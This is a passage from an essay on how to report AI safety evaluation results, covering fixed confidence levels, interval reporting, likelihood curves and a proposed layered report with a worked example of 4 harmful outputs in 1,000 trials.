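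A safety margin chosen after a test would be as suspect as a confidence level chosen after it. Under the EU Code, a provider's safety framework must contain its own criteria for acceptable risk, and METR (2025) includes "appropriate safety margins" in an example framework based on the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text, gives the framework's deadlines as four weeks after the provider notifies the Commission about the model and two weeks before the model goes on the market. A provider writing its first framework could already have its test results by then. It can also change the criteria later if it logs what it changed and why.

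A single fixed level also doesn't suit harms of different severity. A regulator might accept 90% confidence for mild rudeness and want 99.9% for instructions on making weapons. It could set a level for each category in advance, based on costs as in Kaur's rule. Even so, if a developer submitted twenty slightly different versions of a model, each with a true harm rate exactly at the limit, an average of one would pass at the 95% level, so the developer would have to report every submission.

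Publishing the interval at every level prevents the developer from choosing which one to publish, and a regulator in another country can apply a stricter standard without asking for new calculations. But it doesn't produce a verdict, so a developer and a campaign group could each still quote the level that suits them.

The two policies work well together. The regulator decides at the level it fixed, so the guarantee still holds, and everyone else can see how close the decision was.

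### A layered report

A report can combine curves and single intervals by presenting them in several layers of detail. The design below is an untested proposal. It uses an example with 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 independent trials, and assumes that the regulator set a 1% limit and a one-sided 95% confidence level before the test.

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plain sentence | "We found 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 trials. This meets the 1% limit at the required 95% confidence, but would not meet it at 99%." |
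| Intervals | 50% interval: 0.25% to 0.63%. 90% interval: 0.14% to 0.91%. 98% interval: 0.08% to 1.16%. |
| Curve | The likelihood curve from 0% to 1.5%, with a line at the 1% limit |
| Counts and design | Trials and harmful outputs for each family of prompts, the scoring method and its error rate, and the plan for ending the test |

The odd-looking interval levels keep the layers consistent, because the upper end of the 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound used for the verdict. A two-sided 95% interval would include the 1% limit and seem to contradict the sentence above it.

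Others have suggested different reports for different readers. The Canadian post calls for "layered disclosure", with one version for the public, another for governments and a third for developers, mainly to keep dangerous details private. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend matching a document's precision to its audience. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) have built a website that shows the same test record in a "Research" mode and a "Policy" mode.

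Most of the public will see only the one-sentence summary, probably in a news story. It should contain the numbers, because in the experiments on trust, vague warnings reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. It should also mention any serious doubt about the prompts or the scorer, since few readers will read further. A regulator should set the wording in advance, or developers will drop the part about 99%. Statisticians will get little from the summary beyond the counts.

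The three intervals are probably most useful to officials and journalists who know roughly what an interval is. The narrowest should discourage people from treating every rate up to 0.91% as equally plausible, although the rainfall experiment didn't test this. Some members of the public will still take the highest number as the estimate. A statistician could calculate all three from the counts.

An agency's analysts could use the curve to apply Kaur's rule with their own costs and prior odds. Here its heights are about 0.90 at a harm rate of 0.5% and 0.095 at 1%, which gives the ratio of 9.4. A statistician doesn't need the graph for a simple count like this one, but for a METR time horizon or a HiBayES posterior, the curve contains information that readers can't recover from an interval. The public is likely to mistake the curve's height for a probability, so the curve belongs on a later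 page, with a caption that warns against this.

Statisticians need the counts and design most, because these let them redraw the curve and correct for related prompts. Regulators need them to check a developer's work. The public benefits only indirectly, when someone else finds a mistake. The developer can keep the prompts private by labelling each family of related prompts with a number.

Kaur's reporting template is a good starting point for the counts and design. It has 22 fields for each category of harm, including the exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within families and a 95% upper bound. Kaur argues that laboratories already know most of what goes in it. That is true of the counts, but some fields, such as how often the procedure succeeds against a model known to be dangerous, would need new experiments. Kaur admits that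 the success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate. A report on 20 categories would have 440 entries, so a regulator might start with the counts, the correlation and the plan for ending the test.

Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them. Most pairs of model and benchmark (98.2%) had results from only one organisation, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with.

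It's also unclear whether anyone would use the lower layers of a layered report. Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what they needed, but interviews can't show whether such a report improves decisions. Arawjo didn't run a user study of evalstats either, and asks whether people would "still ignore uncertainty" even with well-calibrated statistics.

An agency could test whether the curve helps its staff by giving them realistic audits with known right answers. Some would get only the sentence and the counts, some would also get the intervals, and some would get all four layers, including the curve. The agency could record which pages people opened, how long they took, and whether they approved the right models under a stated set of costs. If the staff with the curve took longer and decided no better, the agency could leave it out and let statisticians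 draw it from the counts.
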